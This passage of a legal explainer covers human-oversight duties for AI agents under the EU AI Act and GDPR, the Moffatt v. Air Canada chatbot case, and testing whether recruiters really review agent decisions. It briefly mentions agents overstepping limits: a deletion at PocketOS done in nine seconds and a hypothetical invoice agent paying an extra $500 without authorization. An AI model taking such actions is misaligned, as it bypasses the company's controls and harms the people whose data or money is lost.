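The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A deployer can take on the provider's heavier duties by changing a system's purpose. For example, if a provider sells an agent for general office work and clearly excludes its use in hiring, a company that sets it up to reject applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system. But if the original provider markets the agent as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would probably regard it as high-risk from the start, even if the terms of service exclude hiring.

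The Commission invited comments on these draft guidelines until July 23, 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The recruiting examples are illustrations.

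| The overseer must be able to | Example in recruiting |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | See that the agent suddenly rejects everyone from one college |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score can make a good application look weak |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "72" means a probability or a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Invite an applicant whom the agent rejected |
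| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the agent while it is sending rejections |

The second requirement is weak because it asks only for awareness of the bias. In the experiments on automation bias, training and instructions didn't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that such a duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer that gives a recruiter 300 applications to check before lunch creates a risk that the software's provider can't remove.

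The stop button also has limits. Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state", but stopping an agent doesn't undo the 120 rejections it has already sent, and the whole deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Delaying the emails would give the recruiter a better chance to intervene.

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It requires separate verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, with exceptions for police and border control. An employer therefore doesn't need a second approver for each rejection.

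### What the company using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. It requires a company to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reinstate an applicant would probably lack the authority, and one who has no time to open the applications would lack the support.

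The company must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If the system affects existing employees, the company must inform them and their representatives before using it.

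None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had appeared by then.

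A private employer that starts using a screening agent before the rules apply has to comply only if the agent's design later changes significantly. The agent might therefore stay exempt for years if it keeps the same model and tools, but probably not if its developer regularly rebuilds it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

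Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires every company that uses AI, including for invoices, to take measures to support the development of "AI literacy" among its staff. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but the 2026 regulation softened this.

### When nobody really decides

EU data protection law already restricts what the screening agent may do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example.

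A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone click "confirm". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the software's result without actually influencing it. For the involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

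The Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to a score for job applicants.

Suppose 300 people apply for a job, the agent shortlists 20, and a recruiter carefully reads those 20 applications. Nobody has read the other 280, so the decisions to reject them are probably solely automated. If a recruiter really decided all 300 cases, Article 22 of the GDPR would no longer apply, but the ranking agent would remain high-risk under the AI Act.

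### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may also have to pay for its software's mistakes under ordinary civil law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died and who had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

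The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a page or a chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

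The decision doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning fits some agents' mistakes better than others. If the invoice agent tells a supplier that the company accepts the $500 delivery charge, and the supplier ships another order because of that, the case is close to Moffatt's. If the agent pays a fraudster, the company has lost its own money, and nobody has relied on a false statement it made. If an agent deletes a customer's data, the contract and the ordinary law of negligence matter more.

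The rejection of the "separate entity" defense applies more broadly, because it doesn't depend on whether the software made a statement or took an action. Under a similar California statute, in effect since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue, for example, that the system didn't cause the harm. In a negligence case, a company could also point to its testing and human review as evidence of reasonable care.

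### Guidance written for agents

IMDA wrote its January 2026 framework specifically for agents. Companies follow it voluntarily, but they remain legally responsible for what their agents do. The framework asks them to:

- **Limit the risks in advance:** choose suitable tasks, and restrict each agent's tools and permissions.
- **Make people accountable:** assign responsibilities inside the company and with its suppliers, and decide where a person must approve.
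- **Use technical controls:** test agents before release, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards.
- **Prepare the users:** explain what the agent can do, and train staff so that they keep their basic skills.

IMDA's framework is more useful than the AI Act for an accounts department. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, so an invoice agent falls outside that category however much money it can move. IMDA's framework starts from what an agent can do and how much harm it could cause, so a company following it would assess the agent's payment tool from the start.

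In the UK, reforms that took effect in February 2026 allow more automated decisions than the GDPR does, with safeguards. The reforms treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, but the report explores likely developments and isn't formal guidance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and covers AI in general.

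California's privacy regulations come closer to defining a real reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, the rules on automated decisions apply to significant decisions such as hiring. Businesses already using automated decision-making technology for these decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

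### Screening applicants and paying invoices

The table compares an agent that ranks applicants with one that pays invoices from other companies, both in the EU.

| Rule | Screening applicants | Paying company suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act | Yes | No |
| Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2, 2027 | Don't apply |
| AI literacy of staff | Applies now | Applies now |
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies now if nobody really decides | Doesn't protect companies |

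Small changes to the invoice agent's job could change the right-hand column. A freelance designer who sends an invoice has data protection rights as an individual, and an automatic refusal to pay several months' income might affect the designer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. If the agent also assesses individuals' creditworthiness, that use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's draft isn't entirely clear about small businesses. It counts sole traders as natural persons, but one example excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data.

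Rules that predate AI also apply to the invoice agent. US securities law, for instance, requires listed companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A standing rule that lets an agent pay any invoice matching its order could be a general authorization, and a clerk's approval of the $4,800 could be a specific one. An agent that pays the extra $500 without either kind of authorization has bypassed the company's controls.

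### A reviewer who approves nearly everything

Suppose the agent recommends rejecting 280 of the 300 applicants, and the recruiter now reviews every case and confirms 277 of the rejections, an approval rate of 99 percent. The recruiter may have done excellent work if the agent was wrong about only three people. Articles 14 and 26 set no maximum approval rate and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

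The provider may have met its duty even if the recruiter was careless. Article 14 requires the system to enable people to oversee it, so a clear display, honest information about the system's limits and a working override count in the provider's favor. But an override button is of little use to overseers who can't recognize a bad recommendation, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers are also supposed to override decisions when necessary.

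The employer's position depends more on the recruiter's working conditions. If the recruiter had 20 minutes to review all 280 rejections, or about four seconds each, the employer would struggle to show that it had provided the support Article 26 requires, or that the recruiter had considered the relevant data for GDPR purposes. Spending five minutes on each application would take about 23 hours, or three working days. An employer that advertises an agent's time savings and also claims to review every case carefully should be able to account for those hours.

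The three reversals show that the recruiter could influence the outcome. They are weak evidence of real involvement in the other 277 decisions, because the recruiter may have looked closely at only a few applications.

An employer could test whether a recruiter properly reviews an AI system's recommendations by planting fictional applications that clearly deserve an interview but are marked for rejection. If the recruiter catches 45 out of 50, approving 99 percent of the recommendations on real applications is compatible with careful review. If the recruiter catches only 7, which is about the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the employer has good reason to doubt that its oversight works. It would then need to reduce the workload, improve the display or replace the reviewer, and also recheck the rejections already sent. The employer should take care in scoring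 the test, because an AI system that evaluates the recruiter's performance may itself be high-risk.
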